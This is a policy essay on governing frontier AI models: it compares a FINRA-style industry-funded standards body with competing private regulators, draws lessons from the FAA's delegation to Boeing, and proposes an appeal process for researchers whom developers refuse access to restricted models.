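In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body would vet models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. AI companies would fund it, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

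The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that supervises American brokerages. Firms that deal with the public must join and pay fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

Industry money could fund salaries that a government agency can't match, which would help with the shortage of experts. This funding need not make the body lenient if the fees are compulsory and companies can't choose their examiners.

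FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, though, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five of them shared the costs equally, each would supply 20% of the budget, compared with an average of about 0.03% for a brokerage. Even with compulsory fees, five companies could easily agree on what they wanted from the body, and the body would have few other places to recruit experts.

The power to slow the industry is the most valuable part of the proposal and the easiest to abuse. Leading companies could use it to hold back a rival that was catching up and call the delay a safety measure. North Carolina's dentists did something similar to the teeth-whitening kiosks. The overseeing agency would therefore have to examine the reasons for each slowdown and be able to reverse it, as the Supreme Court required of states that supervise licensing boards.

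### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposes that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their work and could take away their licences. Clark worked in the industry the proposal would regulate; he was at OpenAI at the time and later helped to found Anthropic.

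*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants different approaches to compete.

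That legal protection would also change how a developer decides whom to admit. In the first section's example, the public should accept a risk of up to 10%. Suppose the developer earns 2 if the customer does no harm and loses 18, mostly in lawsuits, if the customer does. The developer would then accept the same risk as the public, up to 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. If the protection cut its loss to 4.5, it would accept a risk of up to 2/(2 + 4.5), or about 31%. The certifier's standards would then have to exclude the customers whom the developer would otherwise have rejected for fear of lawsuits.

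Letting developers choose their own regulator also encourages leniency, as it did with American savings banks. In the previous section's example, letting applicants choose between two regulators raised wrongful approvals of dangerous applications from 20% to 36%. If a developer could quietly try five, the rate would be 67%. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom". A simple safeguard would be to make developers disclose every regulator they had approached and what each one decided.

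*Both eyes open* (2023) argues that a market with many regulators and overlapping duties would probably resist capture better than a single public regulator, but it doesn't model capture or offer a solution to it. It does model how the government should pay private regulators. Paying them a bounty for each unsafe system they catch works badly, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard regulators are looking. The paper recommends paying regulators regularly and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

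### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades delegated some of its checking to people in the aviation industry, and has done so on a large scale. In 2009 it let Boeing manage a unit of Boeing employees who checked the company's designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing selected and paid them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to low speeds. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know did not know about the extension when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff.

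A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees doing the FAA's work had sometimes known of problems and not reported them. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects and forbidding the company to interfere with them.

American airlines became extraordinarily safe while the FAA was delegating much of its work, so the crashes don't show that all delegation is a mistake. In 2019 the agency's acting head estimated that it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself. The FAA also failed to ask enough about a system that could move the tail without the pilot. But an engineer whose employer loses money from every delay is a poor choice to make the final check on a dangerous design.

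All four designs differ from Boeing's arrangement because they use checkers from outside the company, though a private regulator that depended on one developer for most of its income would come close to it. All four could repeat the failure over MCAS, in which the product changed after the regulator had formed its view of it. Ball points out that developers already change their models' weights almost weekly, and concludes that a regulator should oversee the company instead of approving one model at a time. A regulator that does approve models one by one needs a rule on which changes a developer must report and which require a new test.

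### A researcher whom the company turns away

The remedies in the previous section are easiest to judge in a single case. Suppose a security researcher runs a ten-month-old firm that tests hospital software. She asks for a restricted model to build test attacks, with the hospitals' permission, and the developer refuses. Under Anthropic's current rules, her firm would be too new for that level of access unless it held a recognised credential, and her only recourse would be to reapply to the company.

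A fair process for her would need four things:

1. **Published criteria.** The developer lists what applicants must prove, such as their identity and permission to test, and offers small firms a realistic way to prove it. A new firm might start with supervised access, for example.
2. **A deadline.** The developer decides within ten working days. If it misses the deadline, an outside reviewer decides instead.
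3. **A reasoned refusal.** The developer tells her which criterion she failed and what evidence would change the answer. It may keep its fraud checks secret from her, but not from the reviewer.
4. **An independent appeal.** A reviewer whom the developer neither chooses nor pays reads the whole file and decides within another 20 working days. The reviewer can order the developer to admit her.

The whole process would take about six weeks, well within a lead like Mythos Preview's seven months. A court case could easily outlast it.

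None of the four designs would automatically give the researcher this process, because the gatekeeper in each mainly judges whether a developer's models and practices are safe. The developer can challenge a regulator's decision, but the researcher's complaint is about the developer's choice of customers.

Congress could fix this by making the four requirements a condition of releasing a model only to selected users. The new regulator would publish minimum criteria, and a small panel from several agencies could hear appeals, as one does for classified documents. Panel members with security clearances could read secret evidence. Where the government helps choose the users, as it does for Anthropic's top tier, the law would have to let a rejected applicant challenge the government's part in the refusal, because otherwise the company and the government could each blame the other.

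In the EU, the AI Office could use Article 91 of the AI Act to ask how a developer selects users if that bore on the developer's duties under the Act, but it couldn't use that article to order the developer to admit someone. The Digital Services Act offers a better starting point. Under that law, researchers who want data from the largest online platforms apply to a national regulator, which checks them against published conditions. A platform that objects has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, and the regulator has 15 days to answer. A similar system for AI models would take the first decision away from the company. It would need different conditions, though, because the Digital Services Act requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, which would exclude an applicant who runs a business.

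FINRA already has procedures that an AI standards body could adapt. It must decide a firm's membership application within 180 days, and if it is late, the firm can ask FINRA's board to order a decision. A rejected firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. This is the right structure for the researcher, but 180 days would use up most of a seven-month lead. The AI body would also have to extend these rights to its members' customers. FINRA does something like this by running an arbitration service for investors' disputes with brokerages, although those cases often take a year or more.

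With competing private regulators, the government could require every licensed regulator to enforce the four requirements on its clients. The regulator that the developer hired should not hear appeals, since it would risk losing a customer each time it sided with an applicant. The government could assign each appeal at random to another licensed regulator and fund it with a levy on all developers. Under Ball's voluntary version, a developer that disliked the results could leave the scheme by giving up its protection from lawsuits, so researchers would keep their rights only while the developer valued that protection enough to stay.

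Whichever design Congress or the EU chose, the outside reviewer should also recheck a random sample of the applicants the developer admitted, because appeals seldom correct false approvals.
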